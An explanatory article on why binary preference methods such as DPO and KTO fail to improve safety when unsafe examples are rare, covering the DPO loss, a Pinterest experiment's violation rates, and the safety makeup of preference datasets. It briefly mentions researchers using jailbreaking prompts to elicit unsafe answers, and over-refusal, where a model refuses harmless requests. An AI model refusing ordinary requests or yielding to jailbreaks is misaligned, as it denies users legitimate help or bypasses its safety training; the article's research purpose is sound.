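# Why binary preference methods struggle when safety signals are sparse in the training data

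## What do binary preference methods learn from?

Binary preference methods adjust a language model after its initial training, using feedback that labels a response as either better or worse than another, or as either good or bad. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning.

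Developers use binary preference methods to make models more helpful and safer, which here means less likely to give dangerous advice or produce abusive text. Only some of the training examples bear on safety, though, and researchers at Pinterest suggested in 2024 that a shortage of them might explain weak safety results in one of their experiments. Whether that is plausible depends on how a label changes the model's parameters, which we can see by following a single example from start to finish.

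### One pair, one label

A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. Before preference training, developers usually train the model to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

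*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered such pairs. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For a separate "red-teaming" task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the less harmful one counts as preferred. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

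Other datasets get their labels from other sources. In Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit answers, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. In UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, a language model judges the responses. In all of these datasets, each comparison ends up as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

### From the label to the update

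To turn a label into something trainable, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

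Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or −7 and −9.

DPO never computes these scores separately. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that reinforcement learning pursues, which is to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A constant, β, sets the price of straying. For any given scores, the best solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the score gives

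$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under that best solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. The factor depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the difference between two scores. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, standing in for the best solution, what remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

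$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the "implicit reward" of a response: β times the log of how far training has raised or lowered that response since the start. Training changes the parameters θ so as to lower the loss, and it does so by stepping against the gradient:

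$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\; \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

The factor σ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is one half before training starts, rises towards 1 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and falls towards 0 as the model favours the chosen response more strongly. The term in square brackets is a direction in which a small step always raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

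Suppose a toy model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probability 0.20 for the chosen answer, 0.30 for the rejected one and 0.50 for everything else. Each answer has one adjustable number, a logit, whose exponential is proportional to its probability. In this example, β is 0.1, the usual default of Rafailov and colleagues. The learning rate is 10, which would ruin a real model but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. At the start, both implicit rewards are 0, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. The update adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the chosen answer's logit and subtracts 0.5 from the rejected one's. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.326 for the chosen answer, 0.180 for the rejected one and 0.494 for the rest. The reward gap is now 0.1, the loss is 0.644, and the weight for the next step is 0.475.

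The weight fades slowly. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.1 only when the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by about 22. That gap is less extreme than it sounds for a response of several hundred tokens, since the log-probability is a sum over all of them. The formula does not depend on what the answers are about. If the annotator had marked the other answer as better, the same kind of step would have run in the opposite direction, with the same initial weight.

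In the toy example, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. This isn't guaranteed in a real network, which shares its parameters among all responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, distinguish three ways to reduce the DPO loss. The likelihood of the chosen response can rise while that of the rejected one falls, both can rise with the chosen one rising more, or both can fall with the rejected one falling more. A fall in the chosen response's likelihood is called likelihood displacement.

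### Two neighbouring methods

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) catalogues dozens of DPO variants. One of them, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), still learns from preference pairs but drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) does not use pairs.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) trains on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. The loss takes the log-ratio of a response's probability under the model to its probability under the reference model, and compares it with a baseline $z_0$, which estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference. The loss falls as the log-ratio rises relative to the baseline for desirable responses, or drops for undesirable ones. Two constants, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, weight the two classes, so a developer with one desirable example for every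 ten undesirable ones can weight the desirable examples 10 to 15 times as heavily. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that favouring the undesirable class may work better for tasks such as preventing toxicity. But these weights may not amplify a rare safety signal, because desirable and undesirable responses need not correspond to safe and unsafe ones. Most public datasets also come as pairs, so they counted every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, an assumption they call naive.

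The older method uses a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a numerical score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, then trained a reward model on labellers' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they had the language model answer some 31,000 prompts without human labels and adjusted it towards high-scoring answers with a reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The standard reward model learns from comparisons through the same Bradley–Terry formula as DPO, so both methods start from the same information. But DPO adjusts the language model only on the responses in the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) stress in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*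 that PPO also uses scores for responses the model has just written, including ones unlike anything the annotators compared.

### What a comparison leaves out

A label in a preference pair records which response won. It does not record why, by how much, or whether either response was acceptable.

Preference labels don't record why a response was preferred, so DPO treats helpfulness and harmlessness labels identically. This matters because the two qualities can conflict. Bai and colleagues trained reward models (which they call preference models) mainly on one quality and tested them on the other. The models did much worse than chance. A model that had learned nothing about safety from helpfulness labels would have scored near 50%, so those labels must have taught it to prefer the less safe response more often than not.

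Liu and colleagues list DPO's failure to account for the margin of preference among its main limitations. Standard training treats a pair the same way whether the chosen response is only slightly better than its rival or the rival contains harmful content. The gradient reflects this, since every pair starts training with a weight of one half. If many annotators labelled the same pair, the split of their votes would show how strong the preference was, and the Bradley–Terry model was built for such data. With one label per pair, a model can learn the strength of a preference only indirectly, from patterns across similar pairs.

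The most serious gap for safety is that a preference label doesn't record how good either response is. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset in which chosen responses tend to merit 8 out of 10 and rejected ones 6. A model that already writes at the level of 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen responses more likely. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, where weaker models had written about 80% of the chosen responses. They compared a loss that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses with one that lowers it (and lowers the likelihood of the rejected ones further). The second loss did better, with an average change of +0.64 points against −1.99 on one edition of a general-ability test, and +3.52 against +1.26 on another. The comparison covered one model and did not test safety, but it shows that two datasets with the same labels can require opposite changes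 to the likelihood of the chosen responses.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all scores for a prompt leaves the best model unchanged, so in theory a method can ignore the overall level of the scores without harm. However, the proof concerns a score for every possible response, and a dataset usually has only two per prompt. If both are unsafe, the comparison doesn't include the refusal that should have won.

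*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces the instructions given to its AI judges. The harmlessness judge takes one response and outputs yes or no for whether it is harmful. The judge for the Reddit data takes two responses and predicts which will get more upvotes. If both responses in a pair are harmful, only the harmlessness judge can label them so, because it judges each one separately.

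### Informative, contradictory and uninformative pairs

Labeling each response as safe or unsafe sorts every preference pair into one of three kinds. The invented examples below all answer the question "Do I need to turn the power off before I replace a ceiling light?"

| Kind of pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Effect of the label on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | "Yes. Switch it off at the breaker and test the wires first." | "No, just work quickly." | Favours the safe response |
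| Contradictory | A friendly, detailed guide that leaves the power on | "Turn the power off first." | Favours the unsafe response |
| Uninformative | "Yes, switch it off at the breaker, then test the wires before you touch them." | "Yes, off." | Favours detail; both responses are safe |

The contradictory pair is not necessarily a mistake. An annotator who knows little about wiring could easily prefer the long guide when asked for the more helpful response. In a more worrying kind of uninformative pair, neither response includes turning off the power, and the annotator prefers the more polite one. DPO then raises the probability of one unsafe response relative to another.

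Sorting pairs this way requires a safety judgement on each response, which most preference datasets lack. SafeRLHF, the dataset that Xu and colleagues used, is an exception. Each pair has separate labels for the more helpful response and the safer response, and each response has a safe-or-unsafe flag. Researchers can use the flags to find pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe. However, one of two unsafe responses can still be safer than the other. Sorting by the flags treats such a pair as uninformative, whereas a finer scale might not.

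### How researchers measure safety

The most common tool is a classifier, a model that scores a single response for toxicity or harm without comparing it with another response. Ouyang and colleagues combined automatic scoring with human ratings and found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Averages like this are easy to compute, but they reflect the classifier's errors and can hide a few very bad responses among many mild ones.

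Safety rate is the share of responses that a judge considers safe. Using scoring models that came with SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues measured a safety rate of 41.6% for a Llama-2 model that had ordinary instruction tuning but no preference training. The figure depends heavily on the test prompts. Safety can be sparse in the test as well as in the training data, which makes even a large improvement look small. If only 20 of 1,000 prompts invite an unsafe answer, a model that fails on all 20 still has a safety rate of 98%, and fixing every failure would add only 2 points.

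Attack success rate avoids that dilution by counting only harmful or adversarial prompts. It is the share of those prompts that get an unsafe response, so lower is safer. In the example above, it would fall from 100% to zero. But a model that refuses every request also scores zero. Researchers therefore check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, on a separate set of prompts that only sound risky or are ordinary. Bai and colleagues had already warned that too much stress on avoiding harm produces "safe" responses that fail to address what the person needs. A drop in attack success rate means little until researchers also check how the same model answers harmless questions like the one about the ceiling light.

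## What did the experiment behind the claim find?

The suggestion that a shortage of safety examples holds back binary preference methods came from a comparison of training methods at Pinterest. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (2024), Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu wanted to let developers train for qualities that users' preferences don't reliably reward, such as simple wording or the absence of abuse. In 2025 they published an expanded version, *Unified Preference Optimization*, in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. They added several rival methods to the comparison and renamed their own method Unified Preference Optimization (UPO). The figures below come from the expanded version.

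The finding about DPO and KTO was a by-product of using them as baselines. Badrinath and colleagues wanted to see how safe and readable a model becomes when trained on preferences alone.

### Models, data and methods

The experiment used five models from 2023: LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion. The researchers avoided newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma because those models' developers had already worked on safety, leaving less to improve. The results therefore show how preference training affected models with little prior safety training, and they may not apply to current assistants.

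The training data combined Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Stanford Human Preferences, and OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Badrinath and colleagues deliberately avoided tailoring the mixture to safety or readability, because developers often care about qualities that nobody had in mind when collecting the data.

The experiment reused five model versions that Ethayarajh and colleagues had trained for their work on KTO. These were the SFT model, which served as the starting point, and the models trained on the same preference labels with DPO, KTO, conditional SFT and offline PPO. Conditional SFT trains a model to imitate both responses in a pair, with a marker in the input showing whether the response was chosen or rejected. At test time, the developer supplies the "chosen" marker. Offline PPO rewards chosen responses and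 penalises rejected ones, but it learns only from stored responses, not newly written ones.

The Pinterest team trained the remaining models. Some of their methods also used auxiliary scores, which rate a single response for a quality such as safety. Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO) builds these scores into DPO's comparison of the two responses, while UPO adds a term to KTO that trains the model to imitate high-scoring responses more strongly.

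For safety, the score came from toxic-bert, a freely available classifier that estimates the probability of toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit material. The safety score was 1 minus the highest of the six probabilities. For readability, a standard software tool estimated the school grade $g$ that a reader would need, and the researchers turned that into a reward:

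$$r_{\text{read}} = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{9-g}{5},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

The readability score is 1 for text at grade 4 or below, 0 for text at grade 9 or above, and 0.5 for text halfway between them. The combined auxiliary score weighted safety at 0.95 and readability at 0.05. The researchers set these weights by intuition and did not tune them for the main results.

The researchers left out reinforcement learning methods that generate new responses during training. They estimated that one such run with LLaMA 13B would have taken 26 days on eight A100 processors, not counting the time needed for the updates. The experiment therefore can't show whether ordinary PPO with a reward model would have done better on the same data.

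### What counted as a safety violation

The evaluation used 512 prompts from the same datasets. Since most were harmless, the researchers kept only the most unsafe 10% or 20% for the main safety test. For each of those prompts, the classifier scored both the model's response and the dataset's chosen response in every category. If the model's score was higher by more than 0.001, that category counted as a violation. The reported figure is the share of these comparisons that were violations.

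Suppose the chosen response scores 0.010 for insults and 0.0020 for threats, and the model's response scores 0.015 and 0.0025. The model's insult score counts as a violation because it is 0.005 higher, but its threat score doesn't because it is only 0.0005 higher. If the two responses score the same in the other four categories, the model's response contributes one violation out of six, even though neither response is likely to insult anyone.

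The violation rate measures how often a model's response scores as more toxic than the chosen response, not counting near-ties. A model exactly as toxic as the chosen responses would score higher about as often as lower, so its expected rate could not exceed 50%. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's responses were toxic, and it can't be read like an attack success rate, which judges each response on its own.

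Some of the chosen responses were a poor standard of safety. When a user asked for help finding an online terrorist forum, the chosen response offered links to several. A model that made the same offer just as politely would have passed, because toxic-bert detects abusive language, not dangerous assistance. The test therefore covers only part of what developers usually mean by safety.

### Preference training made the models less safe

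The table gives averages over the five models. The win rate is the share of prompts for which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one, when asked to consider helpfulness, safety and conciseness.

| Method | Violations, most unsafe 10% of prompts | Violations, most unsafe 20% | Readability reward | Reading grade | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.2% | 35.6% | 0.49 | 7.60 | 29.4% |
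| DPO | 50.2% | 46.8% | 0.31 | 8.68 | 22.4% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 43.9% | 0.27 | 9.09 | 20.2% |
| MODPO | 46.8% | 47.9% | 0.32 | 8.71 | 22.1% |
| Offline PPO | 36.6% | 35.3% | 0.40 | 8.14 | 31.7% |
| Conditional SFT | 36.6% | 34.3% | 0.47 | 8.01 | 29.8% |
| UPO | 28.2% | 29.6% | 0.51 | 7.46 | 32.3% |

DPO and KTO both had more safety violations than the SFT model they started from, and this was true of all five models on the most unsafe 10% of prompts. They also made the text harder to read. UPO was the only method in the table that clearly reduced violations below the SFT level, but it had an advantage because the classifier used to grade it had also supplied its training scores. DPO and KTO never used those scores, so this doesn't affect their comparison with SFT.

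The gap between DPO and SFT is probably real, but the published error bars make it look more certain than it is. The error bars on the win rates are as wide as a 95% interval for 512 independent prompts. The most unsafe 10% contains only about 51 prompts, so the interval for one model with a violation rate near 50% should be roughly ±14 points. The published interval is ±5 points, which makes sense only if each category counts as a separate observation. But the categories overlap heavily, since an insulting response will usually score high for toxicity too.

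Counting each response only once would give the difference between two methods, averaged over the five models, an uncertainty of around ±8.5 points. DPO's 14-point deficit against SFT would still exceed that, and KTO's 9.5-point deficit would barely exceed it. Neither calculation includes the variation that retraining the same model might produce.

Another concern is that most violations may have been trivial, because the threshold was only 0.001. Badrinath and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test on LLaMA 7B, counting only responses that scored at least 0.1 higher than the chosen one. UPO had 64% fewer toxicity violations and 70% fewer insult violations than DPO, so its advantage was not limited to trivial differences.

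DPO looks less unusual, though, when compared with offline PPO in the same test. UPO had 57% fewer toxicity violations than offline PPO, which implies that DPO had only about a fifth more than offline PPO. DPO had about a fifth fewer threat violations than offline PPO.

An appendix gives violation rates of 2.72% for SFT, 3.52% for DPO and 3.34% for KTO on the full set of prompts. These must come from a different threshold, because SFT's violations in 35.6% of comparisons on the most unsafe fifth of the prompts would alone put its rate on the full set at 7% or more. DPO and KTO still did worse than SFT, and this measure doesn't depend on picking out a few dozen prompts.

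### The explanation was about MODPO

Badrinath and colleagues gave MODPO the safety scores and put nearly all the weight on safety, but it did no better than DPO. The scores seemed to make no difference, and the researchers suggested two causes. The safety signal was sparse, since the classifier rated fewer than 5% of the responses in the training data unsafe. Many of the pairs were also contradictory, since the chosen response was less safe than the rejected one in 22.2% of pairs and less readable in 54.1%.

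They wrote only that these "could be" the reasons MODPO failed to improve on DPO. The same reasons don't automatically explain why DPO had fallen below SFT, because a method that ignores a weak signal should leave safety roughly where it was.

MODPO and DPO differed only slightly. MODPO's violation rate was 1.1 points higher on the most unsafe 20% of prompts, which is within the published error bars, and 3.4 points lower on the most unsafe 10%. The safest reading is that the two performed equally, which leaves open why the safety scores didn't help.

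The Pinterest team also suggests in an appendix that MODPO may have needed better scores. MODPO's inventors had reported strong results using reward models trained on expert annotations of the dataset. The Pinterest team used a general-purpose classifier instead, because most developers don't have such annotations.

The researchers also trained a version of offline PPO with the auxiliary scores. It had a violation rate of 37.1% on the most unsafe 10% of prompts, compared with 36.6% without the scores. Offline PPO does not compare the two responses in a pair, yet it gained nothing overall from the scores, so binary comparisons alone can't explain why MODPO failed to benefit from them. Training also broke down occasionally in the score-based version of offline PPO, and the researchers suspected that sparse safety scores had made this worse. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, a 2026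 method, still trains directly on pairs while enforcing minimum levels for secondary goals such as safety.

### No experiment isolated either cause

A direct test would change one thing about the data and retrain the model. The researchers could have tested sparsity by adding pairs with unsafe responses while keeping the rate of contradictory pairs fixed, or tested contradiction by removing or reversing the pairs in which the chosen response was less safe. The appendices contain neither experiment, but two of the additional runs are similar.

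One run trained LLaMA 13B using DPO, with each response's auxiliary score written into the prompt. At test time, the researchers asked for a response with the maximum score of 1.0. This might have helped if DPO had only lacked information about which responses were safe, but the violation rate was 51.5%, against 50.2% for ordinary DPO, and the readability reward was 0.28 against 0.29. Badrinath and colleagues again suggested that unsafe responses were too rare and that the preferred response was sometimes the less safe one. The result fits that hypothesis, but it would fit equally well if the model had failed to learn what the number in the prompt meant.

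In the other run, random numbers replaced UPO's safety and readability scores, and the win rate on LLaMA 13B did not fall. The researchers explain that with random scores, UPO's added term in effect trains the model to imitate both responses in every pair, with an average weight of about 1.2, so it acts as a noisy form of SFT alongside KTO.

UPO's violation rate was 17.5 points lower than KTO's on the most unsafe 10% of prompts. Extra imitation alone might explain some of that gap, because the SFT model was already safer than the KTO model. Safety wasn't measured in the run with random scores, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from information about safety and how much from extra imitation.

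### Most contradictory pairs contained no unsafe response

There was no direct test, but the published percentages limit how many pairs can have contained an unsafe response. If fewer than 5% of responses were unsafe, then fewer than 10% of pairs can have contained one, even if no pair contained two. (This assumes that each response appears in one pair, or that the researchers counted it once for each pair it appeared in.) Yet the chosen response was less safe in 22.2% of pairs. At least 12.2 of those 22.2 percentage points, or 55% of the contradictory pairs, must therefore compare two responses that the classifier considered safe.

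In a pair like that, the chosen response might have a toxicity probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. If responses were only flagged as safe or unsafe, the pair would be uninformative, and most people reading the two responses would agree. The 22.2% figure therefore greatly overstates how often annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safer one, which happened in fewer than 10% of pairs.

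It is also unclear whether the labels opposed safety on balance. They pointed the wrong way in 22.2% of pairs, but that figure doesn't determine how often the chosen response was the safer one. It could have been safer in as many as 77.8% of pairs, in which case the labels would favour safety by more than three to one. If most of the remaining pairs were near-ties, it could instead have been safer in fewer than 22.2%, and the labels would oppose safety on balance.

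The direction is clearer for readability, where the chosen response was harder to read in 54.1% of pairs and easier in at most 45.9%. Every response has a reading grade, so readability isn't sparse. Yet the readability reward fell from 0.49 to 0.31 with DPO and to 0.27 with KTO. Contradictory labels can explain these drops, unlike sparsity. If sparsity were the main problem, DPO should have handled readability much better than safety.

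However, a 54.1% majority is too small to explain by itself why DPO lost more than a third of the readability reward. When the harder response won, it may have been much harder to read than its rival, while the easier responses that won were only slightly easier. Or DPO may have learned to favour another feature that tends to come with difficult prose, such as length or detail.

### Other methods used the same labels without the decline

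The results for offline PPO and conditional SFT are the strongest evidence that the data can't be the whole explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained both on the same preference labels as DPO and KTO, including all the contradictory pairs and the same small number of unsafe responses. On the most unsafe 10% of prompts, both had a violation rate of 36.6%, close to SFT's 36.2%. On the most unsafe 20%, their rates were lower than SFT's, but by less than the error bars.

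None of the four methods that relied on preference labels alone made the models clearly safer than SFT. A sparse safety signal could explain this, since labels that rarely favor a safe response over an unsafe one provide little information about the difference. But only DPO and KTO made the models clearly less safe, so the way they use the labels, or the settings of these runs, must have contributed to the decline.

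The pattern was different for readability, where conditional SFT stayed close to SFT, with a reward of 0.47, but offline PPO fell to 0.40. Contradictory labels therefore seem to have affected offline PPO too, though less than they affected DPO or KTO. Offline PPO and conditional SFT may have avoided the larger losses because they learned less from the labels in general. Their win rates were only 0.4 to 2.3 points above the SFT average, which does not suggest a large change in behaviour.

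### DPO and KTO also wrote far longer responses

Length is an obvious candidate for the missing factor. On Pythia 6.9B, the median response from DPO and KTO was more than five times as long as the dataset's chosen response, and about half of their responses were 5 to 100 times as long. Responses from SFT and UPO were close to the chosen response in length. Badrinath and colleagues attribute the poor win rates of DPO and KTO on Pythia mainly to their tendency to ramble or invent things.

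In one of the printed examples of rambling, the DPO version of LLaMA 13B answered the question about terrorist forums with a long list, then wrote the user's next message, answered it, and kept writing both sides of the conversation. A response like this gives a toxicity classifier more text to flag. It also drifts from the prompt, so its content may have little to do with whether the model learned to prefer safe answers.

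The separate results for each model help to test this explanation. The violation rates below are for the most unsafe 10% of prompts.

| Model | SFT violations | DPO violations | KTO violations | SFT win rate | DPO win rate | KTO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 28.5% | 45.8% | 34.9% | 38.4% | 39.1% | 37.5% |
| LLaMA 13B | 34.9% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 41.4% | 36.1% | 41.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41.0% | 62.4% | 56.3% | 19.3% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
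| Pythia 2.8B | 43.3% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 33.1% | 43.9% | 44.1% | 24.5% | 18.6% | 11.7% |

On the Pythia models, DPO and KTO made responses worse in general. KTO's win rate on the smallest model fell from 19.3% to 3.1%, so its higher violation rate may be one symptom of a model that had stopped working properly. A general collapse can't explain why DPO also became less safe on LLaMA, where win rates held up much better. The largest drop there was DPO's on the 13B model, from 41.4% to 36.1%, and the error bars of those two figures overlap. Yet DPO increased violations by an average of 16 points on the two LLaMA models, compared with about 12.5 points on Pythia.

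Length could still have affected the LLaMA results, because the 13B model's responses after DPO were on average more than three times as long as the chosen ones. When GPT-4 judged that model's responses, DPO won 36.1% of comparisons under the researchers' own instructions, which told GPT-4 to avoid rewarding unnecessary length, and 58.1% under the instructions from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Across the methods and settings they tried on LLaMA 13B, average response length and AlpacaEval win rate had a correlation of 0.90.

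The researchers don't list offline PPO among the methods that rambled, and its violation rate stayed level with SFT, as expected if response length drives violations. But its readability reward still fell from 0.49 to 0.40, which is hard to attribute to runaway responses. The labels therefore seem to explain at least part of the readability losses, while the safety losses could be due as much to length as to the rarity of unsafe examples. Scoring only the opening of each response, cut to the same length for every method, would be an easy way to separate the effect of length from these other causes.

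## How often do preference data favour the safer response?

Badrinath and colleagues ran one toxicity classifier on one mixture of datasets. It rated fewer than 5% of responses unsafe, and it rated the chosen response less safe than the rejected one in 22.2% of pairs. Researchers using other tools on other preference data have found such different counts that neither figure represents preference data in general.

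### General-purpose datasets contain little unsafe material

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares five open datasets that developers often use for DPO. TuluDPO, with 272,898 pairs, and ORPO, with 44,218, cover a broad range of tasks. UltraFeedback and the much smaller HelpSteer concentrate on helpfulness, while Code-Preference-Pairs contrasts working code with versions that contain deliberate bugs. A language model labelled every sample for task, difficulty, quality and safety, and rated 95% to 98% of the samples safe.

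By that count, only 2% to 5% of samples raise a safety problem, and the share of pairs from which a model can learn to prefer a safe response over an unsafe one could be lower still. Each sample has a single safety label, so the figures don't show whether the problem was in the prompt, the chosen response or the rejected one. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions followed by two polite refusals might count as an unsafe sample, even though it contains no unsafe response for the model to learn to avoid.

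A small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of examples. In TuluDPO, 2% to 5% would be roughly 5,500 to 13,600 samples. The upper figure is larger than all of HelpSteer, which has 10,681 prompts.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture from the best samples in all five datasets. They ignored the safety labels when choosing samples because, they report, safety has no significant correlation with performance after training. But their benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and coding. None measures whether a model helps with dangerous requests, so the missing correlation isn't evidence that unsafe examples are useless for safety. This finding does suggest one way safety signals could stay sparse, since a developer who selects data by such benchmarks has no reason to keep the few pairs that bear on safety.

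### Why unsafe responses are scarce

Most prompts in these datasets give a model little opportunity to be unsafe. Requests for information make up 38% to 51% of the samples in the four datasets that aren't purely about code. Mathematics and coding together account for another 29% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. When a model solves an equation badly, its answer is wrong but not unsafe, so the preference pair trains it on correctness.

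A model that is already fairly safe will refuse most harmful prompts, so these prompts alone don't solve the problem of sparse safety signals. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, found this when they made new preference pairs from a safety dataset's prompts. They fine-tuned Llama models on a tenth of the dataset's chosen responses, had the models write several answers to each prompt, and used GPT-4 to score them. The answers were typically safe and so similar that few pairs had clearly different scores. To get more varied answers, the researchers resorted to jailbreaking prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training.

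Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models gave unsafe answers, but mixed pairs, with one safe and one unsafe answer, quickly become rare as unsafe answers do. If a model answers harmful prompts unsafely half the time, two independent answers to the same prompt will form a mixed pair in 50% of cases. If it answers unsafely only 2% of the time, the figure falls to 3.9%. If only one prompt in twenty is also harmful, about two pairs in a thousand are mixed. Mixed pairs are rarer still in practice, because some prompts provoke unsafe answers much more often than others, so real answers to the same prompt aren't independent.

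Developers often collect preference data from models that have already had some safety training. As these models become safer, they produce fewer examples that could be used to teach the next model to be safe.

### A dataset built to contain unsafe responses

PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset built by deliberately looking for harmful material. It comes from the same project as SafeRLHF, which Xu and colleagues used, and has had several releases of different sizes. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe a version with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 responses and 166,800 preference records.

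Language models wrote most of the prompts, following guidelines and examples for 19 categories of harm, such as cybercrime, privacy violation and animal abuse. The responses came from Llama models with ordinary instruction tuning. The researchers chose these over the official chat versions mainly to keep the training data transparent and computing costs low. The choice also made unsafe answers easier to get, since chat versions usually have safety training.

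Roughly half of the responses are unsafe. The published split is 54.0% to 46.0%, apparently with safe responses in the majority. People and AI tools together rated 72.5% of the unsafe responses as moderately severe and another 14% as severe. Moderately severe responses usually involve breaking the law and may mean serious harm to individuals.

Some preference records label the more helpful response and the more harmless response separately. Others have a single label, for which annotators weighed both qualities. Separate labels let a developer train on harmlessness without guessing why a response won.

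A dataset can contain many unsafe responses but few informative pairs, because both responses in a pair can be unsafe. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports the mix for an earlier release of about 330,000 pairs and cites figures from Meta's account of training Llama 2.

| Kind of pair | PKU-SafeRLHF, earlier release | Llama 2 alignment data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response chosen over unsafe one | 37.24% | 18% |
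| Both responses safe | 15.68% | 47% |
| Both responses unsafe | 47.08% | 35% |

The three rows in each column add up to 100%, so there are no pairs in which an unsafe response beat a safe one. This is expected for PKU-SafeRLHF, since its annotators were choosing the more harmless response. Yet in almost half of its pairs, even the preferred response was unsafe. Duan and colleagues warn that DPO may learn little more from such pairs than differences of style among unsafe answers.

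That is probably too pessimistic for a dataset with harmlessness labels, because the labels can still favour the less harmful of two unsafe responses. But even in PKU-SafeRLHF, only 37% of pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response.

### The count depends on the detector

Automatic tools for finding unsafe responses differ widely in what they catch. Ji and colleagues tested several on data with known safety labels. The first two columns of figures in the table below show their results. The last column, calculated from those results, gives the share of responses that each tool would flag in a dataset where 46% are unsafe.

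| Tool | Unsafe responses it catches | Safe responses it wrongly flags | Share of all responses it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Perspective API | 11% | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard | 59% | 5.5% | 30.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 10.7% | 45.8% |

OpenAI's tool classifies few responses in this dataset as unsafe, while Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifies nearly half of them as unsafe.

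Duan and colleagues found a similar gap. They ran the PKU-SafeRLHF responses that people had labelled unsafe through Google's Perspective API, which flagged only 3.01%. The Beaver classifier, from the team that created the dataset, flagged 46.65%. They explain that Perspective mainly detects explicit toxicity, such as insults. It often misses answers that calmly recommend something unethical.

The Beaver classifier flagged far more of the responses that people considered unsafe than Perspective did, but it was poor at telling them apart from the rest. It flagged 40.71% of the whole dataset, only 6 percentage points below its rate for the unsafe responses.

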